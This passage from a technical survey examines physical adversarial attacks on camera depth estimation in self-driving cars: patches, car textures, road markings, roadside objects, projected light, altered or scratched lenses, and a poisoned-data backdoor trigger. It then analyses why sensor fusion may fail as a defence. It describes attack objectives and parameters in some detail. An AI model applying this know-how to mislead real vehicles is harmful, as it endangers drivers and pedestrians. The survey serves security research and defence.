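| ManyDepth | 6.3 | 73.2 | 0 | 5.8 |
| MiDaS | 6.0 | 0 | 56.2 | 5.1 |
| Depth Anything | 0.1 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 65.3 |

Every network was vulnerable to a patch made for it, but almost none was vulnerable to a patch made for another network. The strict definition of success exaggerates the difference, because a patch has to produce both errors and stay harmless without the light. When only one of the two errors counts, a patch made for Monodepth2 worked on ManyDepth in 43.5 per cent of cases, and one made for MiDaS worked on Depth Anything in 25.6 per cent. A patch with a single effect would probably transfer better than the table suggests, and training it on several networks at once, as Yamanaka and colleagues did, might help further.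 Still, an attacker who doesn't know which network a car uses is much less likely to succeed than the headline figures suggest.

Depth Anything dates from 2024, and none of these six studies tested a newer model, such as Depth Anything 3. The 65.3 per cent success rate on Depth Anything suggests that training on tens of millions of images does not prevent the attack when the attacker has the network's weights. But that rate comes from digital images, and the BMW test did not include Depth Anything, only Monodepth2, ManyDepth and MiDaS. The errors of 15 to 19 m over a whole car all come from Monodepth2 and DepthHints, which date from 2019.

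## Vehicle textures, road markings, projected light and altered lenses

A flat patch on the back of a van affects only cameras that can see it. From 60 degrees off to one side, the patch looks half as wide as it does from straight behind, and from beside the van it is invisible. Cheng and colleagues found that the error also shrank as the car moved away, and Zhao and colleagues tested their patches only at about 7 m. The attacker also needs physical access to the van to attach the patch, which is meant to change only that van's estimated distance.

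Other attacks avoid some of these limits. A texture over the whole vehicle is visible from every side. Road markings, objects on the verge and projectors work without touching the obstacle. An altered lens travels with the victim's car, so it can affect any obstacle the camera sees. All of these attacks mislead only the camera, and a lidar on the same car would still measure the true distance unless the attacker misled it too.

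### A texture over the whole vehicle

*Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation in Autonomous Driving* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) presents 3D2Fool, an attack that covers a vehicle with a repeating pattern. An image optimised for the surface of one 3D car model would stretch and break up differently on another, because each model has its own rule for wrapping a flat image around its body.

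3D2Fool instead optimises a small square tile. At each training step, it flips or rotates the tile at random, repeats it six times in each direction, and cuts a random piece from the resulting sheet. With a tile of 128 by 128 pixels, the sheet measures 768 by 768 and the piece 512 by 512. A renderer then wraps the piece around the car. Because the cut changes every time, the optimisation cannot depend on a particular detail appearing on a particular door.

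The training images come from CARLA, a driving simulator, with the camera 3 to 15 m from the car and in any direction around it. To prepare the texture for bad weather, the software alters the rendered car O before pasting it into the scene:

O′ = EoT(θ_b ⊙ O + θ_r + θ_f)

The mask θ_b brightens or darkens parts of the car to imitate strong sun and shadow, while θ_r adds rain and θ_f adds fog, both calculated using a depth map. EoT denotes the random changes used in expectation over transformation. The depth loss is almost the same as Cheng and colleagues' whole-car loss, and the attacker needs the network's weights to minimise it.

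The table gives the mean depth error in simulation. In the last column, a pixel counts as affected if its depth changed by at least 10 m.

| Network | Random colours | Best earlier patch, used as a texture | 3D2Fool | Share of car affected by 3D2Fool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2 | 3.07 m | 6.88 m | 12.75 m | 50% |
| DepthHints | 2.83 m | 6.05 m | 10.31 m | 41% |
| ManyDepth | 1.09 m | 3.13 m | 6.78 m | 25% |
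| Robustdepth | 0.24 m | 0.95 m | 2.24 m | 3% |

Even on the most vulnerable network, the texture changed the estimated depth by 10 m or more over only half of the car on average. Zheng, Lin and colleagues write that the car vanishes from the depth map, which may be true of the pictures they show. The texture hardly affected Robustdepth, which was trained on simulated bad weather. The comparison with earlier patches is limited because those patches were designed to lie flat on one surface. It shows that they make poor textures when wrapped around a car, but not whether a texture works better than a flat patch viewed from behind the car.

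The errors at different viewing angles suggest that it may not. On Monodepth2, the error exceeded 20 m from 60 to 120 degrees and from 230 to 300 degrees, which are probably views of the car's sides. These ranges cover 130 of the 360 degrees, so if the test images were spread evenly, the average error over all other angles was at most about 9 m. The texture adds most where a flat patch on the rear is useless, such as at a junction where another car crosses, and less for a driver following in the same lane. Most of the attacks compared, including 3D2Fool, worked well at distances up to about 9 m and weakened beyond that.

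The same tile also worked on other shapes, producing errors on Monodepth2 of 14.11 m for trucks, 15.07 m for buses and 8.37 m for pedestrians. The tiling contributed more than the simulated weather. The error on cars was 7.67 m without either, 8.15 m with the weather alone, 11.06 m with the tiling alone and 12.75 m with both. Compared with a cloudy day, sunshine and rain each reduced the error by less than 4 per cent. Fog increased the error, which Zheng, Lin and colleagues attributed to Monodepth2, since the network also makes mistakes in fog without an attack.

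The study's physical test used a 1:24 model of a Tesla Model Y, about 20 cm long, rather than a real car. The researchers photographed it 300 times with a phone. The average error in the network's depth output was 10.21 m outdoors and 10.67 m indoors, although the toy car stood close to the phone. The test shows that the pattern survives printing and ordinary light, but a full-size car would add seams, dirt, reflections and much longer distances. The test used only Monodepth2, and Zheng, Lin and colleagues left attacks on networks with unknown weights to future work. Sun, Shi and colleagues (2025) have since presented a black-box 3D attack in *Breaking Monocular Depth Estimation with DepthHack*.

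Researchers have also designed whole-vehicle textures to attack cars that measure depth with two cameras. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) describes one texture that blends a vehicle into its background in the stereo depth map and another that makes the vehicle appear closer.

### Markings on the road

Painting a whole vehicle requires the attacker to have even more access to the obstacle. *Beware of Road Markings* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem with an attack called AdvRM, which places the optimised pattern on the road and disguises it as an ordinary marking. The attack exploits the paper's finding that depth networks with different architectures rely heavily on the road when they estimate how far away an obstacle is. This fits van Dijk and de Croon's finding that networks estimate distance largely from where an obstacle meets the road. Because the marking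 stays in place, it can shift the estimated distance of any car or pedestrian that comes near it.

Liu, Wu and colleagues measure the effect relative to the original distance. With D for the depth before the attack and D′ for the depth during it, the mean relative shift ratio over the pixels of the obstacle is

ξ = Σ (D′ − D) / Σ D

They tested the marking in real scenes as well as on datasets, and report a ratio of about 1.507 averaged over eight networks. At that ratio, a car 20 m away would appear to be 50 m away.

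In *Guided Diffusion-based Generation of Adversarial Objects for Real-World Monocular Depth Estimation Attacks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated the road-marking attack on 459 KITTI scenes with five networks and got a much smaller effect. The average ratio was 0.18, which makes a car at 20 m appear to be at 23.6 m. The ratio was 0.04 on Depth Anything, the only transformer of the five.

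Chen and colleagues were promoting a competing attack, so they had little reason to make AdvRM perform as well as it could. But the test conditions also differed. According to them, the original evaluation used very regular straight roads with obstacles inserted by software, while theirs kept the obstacles and geometry of real recordings. Many of their targets were parked cars and pedestrians beside the road, where a marking on the carriageway probably has less influence. The two evaluations also used different sets of networks. A marking can evidently change the estimated depth of an obstacle it does not touch, but the size of the effect depends so much on the scene that 1.507 is a poor guide to what would happen on an ordinary street.

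### Ordinary objects at the roadside

Ordinary objects may be enough for an attack, without any unusual pattern. In *π-Jack* (2024), Zheng, Hu and colleagues placed poles, flags and clumps of grass where they would disrupt the perspective cues that a depth network uses. They first computed which parts of an image most affect Monodepth2's depth estimate for a chosen target. For a road sign, these were the pavement and the distant trees along the horizon, and for a car, they were the road and a building beside it. The network estimates distance partly from lines that converge and textures that blur as they recede, so a new object with a similar line or texture can make it assign the wrong distance to the target.

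The attacker looks for the object o, position (x, y, z) and orientation ρ that maximise

Σ | D(u, v) − D_{o,x,y,z,ρ}(u, v) |

over the pixels (u, v) of the target. The first step is to find places worth trying. Software erases one region of the image at a time, fills it in with plausible background, and records how much the target's depth changes. It keeps the influential regions where someone could put an object without blocking traffic. Next, it tries out many placements at once by inserting a 3D model of the object with matching light and shadows. Each candidate placement moves partly towards the best one it has reached itself and partly towards the best one in the whole group. To make the result hold up for a moving car, the score is an average over five video frames and five slightly different lighting conditions.

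This makes it a black-box attack, but the attacker still needs the camera's focal length and mounting position, and the depth maps that the system produces for chosen images. Those depth maps are hard to get out of a commercial car, although Zheng, Hu and colleagues cite earlier work that managed it. They also report that a placement found on one network works slightly less well on another.

On 500 KITTI scenes with Monodepth2, DepthHints and ManyDepth, the average error was 14.75 m. Long, thin objects caused the largest errors, with medians of 25.77 m for flags and 21.10 m for barrier poles, compared with 10.15 m for rubbish bins and 4.21 m for roadblocks. A pole with an area of 0.2 m² caused a larger error than a bin of 1.4 m² because its shape extends across the image towards the target. The effect stayed roughly constant when the object was 5 to 20 m from the camera, but at 40 m the median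 error could be as low as 3 m.

The 14.75 m figure is based on absolute differences, so an obstacle that seems closer counts as much as one that seems further away. Zheng, Hu and colleagues say that the optimisation does not determine which will happen. In one of their examples, a ladder makes a distant tree appear almost as near as the ladder, which could cause needless braking but would not hide an obstacle. Trees were the easiest targets, with a median error of 19.68 m, compared with 11.18 m for vehicles and 10.15 m for traffic signs.

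Zheng, Hu and colleagues also set up real objects and recorded them with the factory-fitted front camera of an Audi Q7. In simulated driving, the attack led to lane-change errors, sudden braking and collisions.

### Objects drawn by an image generator

Chen and colleagues combine an optimised pattern with an object that looks as if it belongs in the scene. They start with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture by removing a little of the noise at each step. They call the method "training-free" because it uses an existing generator without retraining it, but the attacker does need the weights of the depth network.

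Their software first divides the street image into regions outside the target and slightly alters each one in the direction that most changes the target's depth. The regions with the largest effect are where the new objects will go. A model that handles both images and text then suggests something plausible for each place, and the generator draws it. While it draws, the attack tries to minimise

L = ‖ f(z) − 2 f(x) ‖²

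over the target, where f(x) is the depth in the original image x and f(z) the depth in the altered image z. The factor 2 means that the attacker wants the distance to double.

Adding the gradient of L straight to the picture at every step gave strange textures, because the generator had never learned to draw them. Chen and colleagues therefore filter the gradient through the generator itself. If s is the generator's own correction at a given step and δ is the gradient of L, the new correction is

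s′ = s − γ J δ

Here γ sets the attack's strength, and the Jacobian J describes how the generator's correction responds to small changes in the picture. Multiplying by J strengthens the parts of δ that change recognisable content and weakens the parts that only add noise.

The table compares the results with the road marking, using the same shift ratio as before:

| | Monodepth2 | DepthHints | ManyDepth | MonoDEVSNet | Depth Anything | Average |
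|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road marking | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| One object | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Two objects | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Four objects | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.46 |

With four objects, a car at 20 m appears to be at 29.2 m. A single road marking was more effective than a single object on three of the five networks and on average, although Chen and colleagues conclude that their method consistently beats the marking. The method's advantage comes mainly from using several objects, all of which an attacker would have to put up. Depth Anything was again the least affected network, but its relative error of 0.29 still makes a car at 20 m appear almost 26 m away.

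They also tested the method without each of its parts, on Monodepth2 with four objects. In random places, the objects produced a ratio of 0.12 instead of 0.59. In the best places but without the depth loss, the ratio was −0.04. Natural-looking objects in influential places therefore had almost no effect until the optimisation changed their appearance. Ordinary objects caused large errors in π-Jack, but that attack searches for the most harmful kind of object, position and angle in every scene. Its error measure also counts errors in both directions, whereas opposite errors cancel in the shift ratio. Both results can therefore be right, and together they suggest that a flag or a bin is dangerous only if an attacker has searched carefully for where to put it.

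The ratios in the table all come from digital tests. Chen and colleagues also printed their objects and placed them in real surroundings. With this method, the attacker doesn't need to touch the obstacle, but the attack may still be limited by viewing angle, because a flat printed object would again look different from the side.

### Projected light

A projector changes how an obstacle looks without leaving anything behind. The difficulty is predicting what the camera will record, because this depends on the projector, the surface, the other light in the scene and the camera's noise. Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues (2025), in *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation*, don't try to simulate any of this. They project a pattern onto the real object, photograph it, run the depth network on the photograph and score the result. The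 score is

Σ | d_est − d_target |

over the lit area, where the target is the depth map of the same scene with the object taken away. A perfect pattern would make the object disappear into the background.

The search starts with random patterns, about 30 per round, then shifts the distribution it draws from towards the patterns that scored best. This black-box search needs only the network's depth maps. One pattern made the right half of a locker vanish in simulation but had a much weaker effect when the researchers projected it onto the real locker, which supports the approach.

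All of this took place in a model room at 1/12 scale. Most of the tests used a 2016 indoor depth network by Laina and colleagues, on which parts of a locker and a gas stove and almost all of a sofa disappeared. The last test used the small version of Depth Anything V2. To measure how much of the object was left, Kusakabe and colleagues averaged

e = | d_attack − d_background | / | d_original − d_background |

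over the lit area, so e is 1 for an object that is fully present and 0 for one that has vanished. For Depth Anything V2, e was 0.312. The pattern had removed more than two thirds of the depth difference between the locker and the wall behind it.

That is the clearest physical success against a recent depth network among the attacks in this section, but it would be hard to carry out on a road. The search ran for up to 1,700 rounds of 32 patterns, or 54,400 photographs. At one photograph per second, it would take about 15 hours, and the object, camera and lighting would have to stay the same throughout. Projected light can only brighten a surface, so it can change little in daylight. Kusakabe and colleagues also acknowledge that their patterns are easy to see.

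### A lens in front of the camera

The remaining optical attacks change the camera. Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Optical Lens Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation for Autonomous Driving*, put an extra lens in front of the camera. A concave lens, which is thinner in the middle, makes everything look smaller and so further away, while a convex lens can make everything look larger and closer.

The size of the error follows from the formula for apparent size. If a lens multiplies every height h in the image by m, a network that assumes the usual height H of a car computes

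Z′ = f × H / (m × h) = Z / m

If the image is 20 per cent smaller, the magnification m is 0.8 and the apparent distance Z′ is 1.25 times the true distance Z. A car at 20 m that covered 54 pixels now covers 43 and appears to be at 25 m.

A lens also deceives networks that rely on the ground contact point, because it shrinks the gap y − y_h between the wheels and the horizon. For a camera at height Y, the contact-point formula then gives

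Z′ = f × Y / (m × (y − y_h)) = Z / m

which is the same error. The networks that van Dijk and de Croon tested ignored a change in size alone, but with a lens the two clues agree with each other and are both wrong.

The strength of the lens and its distance from the camera determine m. For a distant object and a thin concave lens with a focal length of F (taken as a positive number), mounted at a distance s in front of the camera's own lens, the thin-lens equation leads to

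m ≈ F / (F + s)

A concave lens with F = 20 cm, placed 5 cm from the camera, gives m = 0.8. For a convex lens closer to the camera than its focal length, the formula becomes m = F / (F − s), so a 20 cm lens at 4 cm gives m = 1.25 and moves the car from 20 m to 16 m. The extra lens also blurs the image. The concave lens in this example forms a tiny image only 25 cm from the camera, which is focused for distant traffic. Zhou and colleagues therefore include blur in the calculation when they choose the focal length.

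To plan the attack, an attacker needs data about the lens and the camera but not the weights of the depth network. However, the attacker must have access to the victim's car, and anyone who looks at the camera may notice the attachment. The lens enlarges or shrinks the whole scene by about the same factor, so a defender could in principle detect it by checking one known length, such as the width of a lane.

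### Scratches on the lens

A scratch is much less conspicuous than an extra lens, and it can affect one vehicle without changing most of the scene. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) engrave one or a few lines on a camera's lens or protective cover. The scratch usually has no effect, but when a headlight or reflected sunlight shines on it, it scatters the light into a bright streak across the image. If the light comes from the vehicle ahead, the streak lies near that vehicle and moves with it.

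The streak is much larger than the scratch because the scratch is so close to the lens. A camera focused on distant traffic turns each point of the scratch into a blurred spot. In the thin-lens model, the diameter of the spot is about

c = A × f / d_s

where A is the width of the aperture, f the focal length and d_s the distance from the scratch to the lens. For example, with a 4 mm aperture, a focal length of 8 mm and a scratch 20 mm away, c is 1.6 mm, more than a quarter of the width of a 6 mm sensor. A scratched line becomes a row of such spots, which merge into a streak.

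The attacker can choose only each scratch's angle and its offset from the centre. Two scratches therefore have four parameters, which can be chosen with about 100 trials on a computer. The trials require a similar depth network and approximate camera data, but no gradients. The attacker cannot adjust a scratch once it is on the car, so they look for scratches that work across all the frames in which a vehicle appears.

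He and colleagues tested Monodepth2, md4all and DCPI-Depth on nuScenes, a set of driving recordings that includes night scenes. The table shows how much the estimated distance changed at night, as a percentage of the true distance. For the columns headed "new vehicles", the researchers optimised the scratches on some scenes and tested them on others, with vehicles at similar distances and angles.

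| Network | Random scratches | Aiming for closer | Closer, new vehicles | Aiming for further | Further, new vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2 | −7.8 | −29.1 | −25.1 | +8.5 | +2.9 |
| md4all | −3.3 | −32.4 | −12.1 | +23.0 | +28.2 |
| DCPI-Depth | +6.2 | −8.8 | −6.3 | +35.9 | +22.2 |

Optimised scratches had a larger effect than random ones on every network, but their effect on vehicles not used in the optimisation varied widely. Each network's distance estimates were also much easier to shift one way (nearer or further) than the other. On two of the three networks, the attack could make a vehicle at 20 m, even a new one, appear at least 4 m further away. The effect on networks that detect vehicles in 3D from a single image was smaller, at most 8.5 per cent.

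For the physical test, the researchers mounted two cameras one above the other, engraved the cover of one and left the other clean. They used the scratch pattern optimised on nuScenes without adapting it to the test site. A white SUV then drove towards the cameras. The distance estimates shifted most when the SUV was between 15 and 30 m away. The strongest effect was on md4all by day, which estimated about 20 m from the clean camera's images and about 26 m from the scratched one's. At night, the scratches made the same network underestimate the distance instead. Acrylic and glass covers gave similar results.

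The controls make this test more convincing than most physical tests in the field. With the SUV's lights off at night, the scratched cover changed the average estimate by only 0.1 per cent for md4all and −1.6 per cent for OVM3D, a 3D detector. However, estimates made through two clean covers differed by 3.3 and 5.7 per cent at night, so part of any small shift may come from the difference between the cameras. The cameras stood on tripods, and the scratch works only when a vehicle passes through the range of distances and angles the attacker designed it for.

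In a separate test, He and colleagues scratched one side of a commercial stereo camera. The camera then measured a surface at about 2 m when the real one was 21 m away. The scratch left a streak in that side's image, and the clean image from the other side did not cancel it.

He and colleagues also compared the average shifts in physical tests:

| Attack | What the attacker has to reach | What the attacker needs to know | Physical test | Shift |
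|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D2Fool | The whole obstacle | Network weights | 1:24 model car | 10.4 m |
| π-Jack | The roadside | Depth maps and camera data | Real objects | 10.1 m |
| Added lens | The victim's camera | Lens and camera data | Real driving scenes | 2.7 m |
| Scratches | The victim's camera, once | Outputs of a similar network, camera data | Approaching SUV, fixed cameras | 4.7 m by day, 7.0 m at night |

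These figures give only an order of magnitude, because the networks, distances and averaging methods all differ. The largest shift comes from a test with a toy car, and π-Jack's figure counts errors in either direction. The scratch attack had the best-controlled test of the four, but it also needs the most restrictive conditions to work.

### A trigger planted during training

All the attacks so far exploit weaknesses that a network acquired by training on unaltered data. *BadDepth* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) instead introduces a weakness through a backdoor attack. The attacker publishes a dataset with some falsified examples, and a network trained on it works normally until a certain trigger appears in its input. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the network or control its training, but the attack works only if a developer uses the poisoned data.

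The trigger is a plain white patch, not an optimised adversarial pattern. Guo and colleagues print it, photograph it and adjust the digital version to the colour the camera recorded, repeating this until print and image match. They paste the patch onto a car in a training image and use another network to find the car's outline. In the matching depth map, they erase the car's distance values and use a third network to repair the area around it. To prepare the trigger for real roads, they rotate, resize and recolour the altered images and add simulated fog, snow and frost.

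The tests covered four networks that learn from measured distances: BTS, IEBins, NeWCRFs and DCDepth. The trigger appeared in 10 per cent of the training images, though 5 per cent was enough for a strong effect. With the trigger on the car, the networks estimated depth to within a factor of 1.25 of the true value for between 17 and 33 per cent of the car's pixels. That share stayed below 43 per cent under every simulated change of view and weather, whereas with older backdoor methods the networks often recovered the depth of most of the car in snow and frost.

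On images without the trigger, the poisoned networks were almost as accurate as clean ones by the same measure. IEBins, for example, scored 97.4 per cent instead of 97.8. But the root-mean-square error, which gives large mistakes more weight, rose by between 37 and 60 per cent on all four networks, so Guo and colleagues' conclusion that normal operation does not suffer does not hold for large errors. A developer who compared this error with a clean network's could notice that something was wrong.

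Guo and colleagues say that the trigger also works in the physical world. The method depends on false depth labels, so it does not directly apply to self-supervised networks such as Monodepth2, which train without depth labels.

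## Why combining sensors is expected to stop attacks

Printed patches, road markings and scratched lenses mislead only the camera, so a car that also has a lidar still measures distance correctly. Whether this prevents a crash depends on how the software combines the two sensors.

### Three ways to combine a camera with a lidar

*Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three kinds of fusion by what passes between the sensors. A car 1.5 m tall and 1.8 m wide covers 54 by 65 pixels in a KITTI image when it is 20 m ahead. It also returns perhaps a few hundred lidar points, since one KITTI car in the paper's tests returned 238 from 25 m away.

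In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the software compares only their finished detections. The camera detector draws a rectangle around the car and labels it. The lidar detector, which never receives the image, outputs a 3D box at 20 m. The software then projects that box into the image and checks how well the two rectangles overlap. Khan and colleagues give the usual matching rule, which accepts a pair if

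IoU = (area of the overlap) / (total area the two rectangles cover) > τ

where τ is a preset threshold. If the lidar's rectangle has the right size but lies 10 pixels to one side, the overlap is 55 pixels wide and the total width is 75, so the IoU is 0.73 and the boxes match at a threshold of 0.5. The final box can then take its distance from the lidar and its label from the camera. If a box has no partner, other rules decide which sensor has priority. Baidu's Apollo and Autoware.AI, two open-source driving systems, both used hard-coded rules of this kind when Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, examined them. Such rules are easier to debug than a neural network, and engineers can swap one detector for another.

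In cascaded fusion, the camera detector first draws a rectangle around the car in the image. The software extends this rectangle into the scene to form a frustum, the 3D region that projects into the rectangle and widens with distance. For this car, the frustum is 1.8 m wide at 20 m and 5.4 m wide at 60 m. The lidar network receives only the points inside the frustum, picks out those that belong to the car, and fits the final 3D box around them. If the camera detector draws no rectangle, the car's points never reach the lidar network.

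In feature-level fusion, a neural network merges the sensors' internal representations before it detects any object. Many current detectors do this in bird's-eye view. The lidar branch sorts its points into the cells of a top-down grid and computes features for each cell from details such as the points' height and density. The camera branch must place its features in the same grid, but a pixel gives only a direction, so the branch usually estimates each pixel's distance to find the matching cell. The network then combines the two sets of features cell by cell, and a single detector outputs one box per object, so the camera and lidar never produce separate detections. Because the camera branch does its own form of monocular depth estimation, an attack that shifts the car from 20 m to 26 m could put the camera's features 6 m behind the lidar's.

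### The argument and its premises

Cao, Wang and colleagues give the strongest form of the security argument for multi-sensor fusion (MSF), although they later challenge it. They write that as long as an attack doesn't affect every sensor, "there always exists a possible MSF algorithm" that can use the intact sensors to expose or stop the attack. They report that researchers widely recommended fusion as a general defence for this reason.

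Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, makes a similar argument about accidental failures. It splits perception into a camera subsystem and a lidar and radar subsystem, then calculates the chance that the whole system misses an important object by multiplying the chances that each subsystem misses it. In *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020), Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, compares this to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely both are to crash at the same moment. Mobileye doesn't extend the argument to systems that merge all their sensors into a single model of the surroundings. It calls those sensors complementary rather than redundant, because the system relies on all of them together.

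Experiments also support the argument. Hallyburton and colleagues added up to 200 false lidar points to KITTI scenes, arranged like a partly hidden car, without considering what the camera would show there. This often fooled detectors that used lidar alone, but it generally succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time against three of the four camera-lidar fusion networks they tried it on. The exception, EPNET, was unreliable even without an attack, as nearly 40 per cent of its detections were false.

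But the existence of a suitable algorithm does not mean that the car runs it. An algorithm that ignores the camera defeats an attack on the camera, and one that ignores the lidar defeats an attack on the lidar, but neither defeats both attacks. For fusion to protect a particular car, three premises have to hold:

1. At least one sensor still carries correct evidence about the obstacle.
2. The fusion method gives that evidence enough weight.
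3. If the sensors conflict, the system notices.

If correct evidence survives and carries enough weight, the car detects the obstacle despite the attack. Noticing a conflict is a backup for when the weighting goes wrong, because the car can then slow down or hand over control. The kind of fusion affects all three premises:

| | Correct evidence survives | It gets enough weight | The system notices a conflict |
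|---|---|---|---|
| Late fusion | One detector must find the obstacle without help from the other sensor | Written rules decide, and engineers can inspect them | A box without a partner is a visible conflict |
| Cascaded fusion | Correct lidar points help only inside a camera rectangle | The lidar has no influence where the camera detector finds nothing | An empty frustum can expose a false camera detection, but nothing exposes a missed one |
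| Feature-level fusion | Weak evidence from both sensors can add up to a detection | Learned weights decide, and engineers cannot easily inspect them | There are no separate answers to compare unless engineers add a check |

### What independence contributes

The probability that both sensors miss an obstacle is

P(both miss) = P(camera misses) × P(lidar misses, given that the camera has missed)

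Suppose that a camera and a lidar each miss 5 per cent of obstacles. If their errors are independent, a miss by one does not make a miss by the other more likely, and both miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 per cent of obstacles, or one in 400. Now suppose that an object causes both sensors to miss it 90 per cent of the time. Its joint miss rate is 360 times as high.

Ordinary testing might not reveal the problem. If one obstacle in a thousand were of this kind, the average joint miss rate would rise only from 0.25 to 0.34 per cent. But an attacker would deliberately put that obstacle in the road. Cao, Wang and colleagues designed 3D-printed objects of this kind, which the next section examines.

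Errors are not independent even without an attacker. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran one camera-only and one lidar-only detector on 187,544 objects from nuScenes and recorded which of the two found each object. Multiplying the separate miss rates gives the joint rate that independence would predict:

| Objects | Camera detector missed | Lidar detector missed | Both missed, if independent | Both missed, measured |
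|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 13.2% | 19.7% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 26.6% | 35.2% |
| Beyond 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 47.9% | 58.3% |
| Cars at all distances | 42.6% | 28.3% | 12.1% | 23.0% |

For cars, the measured rate was almost twice the prediction. Distance explains part of this gap, since a faraway car gives the camera few pixels and the lidar few points. But the gap remains within each distance band, probably because small or partly hidden objects are also hard for both sensors.

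The absolute rates are a poor guide to how often a real car would fail to brake. A detection counted only if its box overlapped the true box enough when viewed from above, so the misses include objects that a detector found but located inaccurately. The rates also depend on which two detectors the researchers chose. Still, the comparison shows that multiplying separate miss rates can seriously underestimate the joint rate, even when no one is trying to make the sensors fail together.

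### Whether the correct evidence gets enough weight

A model that combines sensors can produce a wrong output even when an attack leaves one of them intact. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five models that combine a camera with radar, altering the data from one sensor at a time. Blurring the images or distorting them with a simulated lens severely reduced the accuracy of both object detection and depth estimation, often at moderate strength, although the radar data remained correct. Altering the radar data did less damage, which they attribute to the models' strong dependence on dense camera features and their use of filters and confidence weights on sparse radar measurements. The size of this difference depends partly on the settings, because there is no common scale for comparing the strength of a blur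 with that of a radar attack.

Giving one sensor priority would also cause errors. In the nuScenes data, 16.8 per cent of traffic cones were found only by the camera detector and 14.3 per cent only by the lidar detector. For trucks, the shares were 2.9 and 24.2 per cent. Objects found only by the camera detector were most common between 10 and 30 m, although engineers often assume that lidar is the more reliable sensor at short range.

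A network can learn to adjust the weights to the situation, but Cao, Jaber and colleagues object that engineers cannot audit the result before the car is on the road. They propose adding a reliability score that engineers can inspect. For each cell of the grid, their software estimates the share of objects that the camera and lidar detectors would find there, S_C and S_L. The weight of sensor m is then

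α_m = exp(s_m) / (exp(s_C) + exp(s_L)), with s_m = w_m · F_m + λ log S_m

F_m stands for the sensor's features in that cell, and the model learns w_m and λ during training. Suppose λ is 1 and the features favour neither sensor. If the camera detector usually finds 40 per cent of objects in a cell and the lidar detector finds 80 per cent, the camera gets a weight of one third and the lidar two thirds. The method raised the accuracy score of BEVFusion, a widely used bird's-eye-view detector, from 68.5 to 69.6 out of 100.

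However, the scores come from ordinary traffic, and an attack can make a normally reliable sensor give false readings. One input to the reliability estimate is the local density of lidar points. An attacker who injects false points would raise that density and might increase the lidar's weight where its data are false. Cao, Jaber and colleagues did not test the method against attacks.

### Why a conflict has no neutral resolution

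Suppose one sensor reports an obstacle and the other reports an empty road. If the car brakes only when both report an obstacle, an attacker can hide a real one by fooling either sensor. If one report is enough, an attacker can fool a single sensor to make the car brake for an obstacle that isn't there. If the car instead slows down whenever the sensors disagree, an attacker can still slow it at will.

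The following figures are again illustrative. They assume that each sensor independently misses 5 per cent of real obstacles and reports a false one in 5 per cent of cases, and that an attack on a sensor always works.

| Rule for braking | Real obstacle missed | Missed when an attack hides it from one sensor | False obstacle accepted | Accepted when an attack adds it to one sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
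| Either of two sensors | 0.25% | 5% | 9.75% | 100% |
| Both of two sensors | 9.75% | 100% | 0.25% | 5% |
| Two of three sensors | 0.73% | 9.75% | 0.73% | 9.75% |

The joint miss rate of 0.25 per cent, which makes fusion look so safe, therefore applies only if the car accepts either sensor's word. Cascaded fusion in effect requires both, because an object needs a camera rectangle and lidar points inside it. This helps to explain why the two cascaded networks that Hallyburton and colleagues tested resisted false lidar points so well: where the camera showed an empty road, there was no frustum to contain them. For the same reason, an attack that hides a car from the camera detector hides it from the whole system. (False points inside the frustum of a real car are a different matter, which a later section covers.)

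Mathematical work on sensor attacks explains why two sensors alone cannot establish which reading is correct. *Linear system security* (2017) distinguishes detecting an attack from correcting it. In one of its examples, a system with seven sensors, an attacker must alter at least five to be undetectable, but altering three can be enough to prevent a reliable correction. If two sensors measure the same quantity exactly, altering one creates a visible conflict but leaves no way to tell which value is true. According to a theorem in *Secure Estimation and Attack Isolation for Connected and Automated Driving* (2021), the true value is recoverable only if the attacker has altered fewer than half of the measurements, which rules out recovery when one of two is altered. A real car has other information that may resolve the conflict, such as earlier frames or a map, but the outcome then depends on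 whether that information is correct.

A third sensor allows a majority decision. For braking, Mobileye describes a system that follows the camera and radar if they agree and otherwise defers to the lidar. In the table, a majority of three keeps both kinds of error below 1 per cent when there is no attack. Once an attacker controls one sensor, an error by either of the others is enough to cause a wrong decision, and the error rate rises to 9.75 per cent. The calculation again assumes that the sensors' errors are independent, and Mobileye states the same assumption in its slides on the method. According to the slides, a majority isn't defined for decisions with more than two possible answers, such as where the lane runs, because three sensors can give three different positions. Mobileye instead has one system propose an answer and a second check whether it is valid. If the second rejects it,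 the car uses the answer from a third.

Noticing a conflict between sensors is also less useful when conflicts are common. In the nuScenes comparison, one detector found an object that the other missed for 31 per cent of all objects, with no attacker involved. Many of those objects would not have affected the car's path, but a car that treated every such disagreement as an attack would raise alarms constantly. Engineers therefore have to tolerate some disagreement, and an attacker can try to stay within that limit.

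## Objects that mislead the camera and the lidar together

Checking for conflicts between sensors only helps if the sensors disagree. If the camera and lidar detectors both miss an object, their outputs agree that the road is empty, and no fusion rule can recover it. This violates the first of the three premises, that at least one sensor still provides correct evidence about the obstacle.

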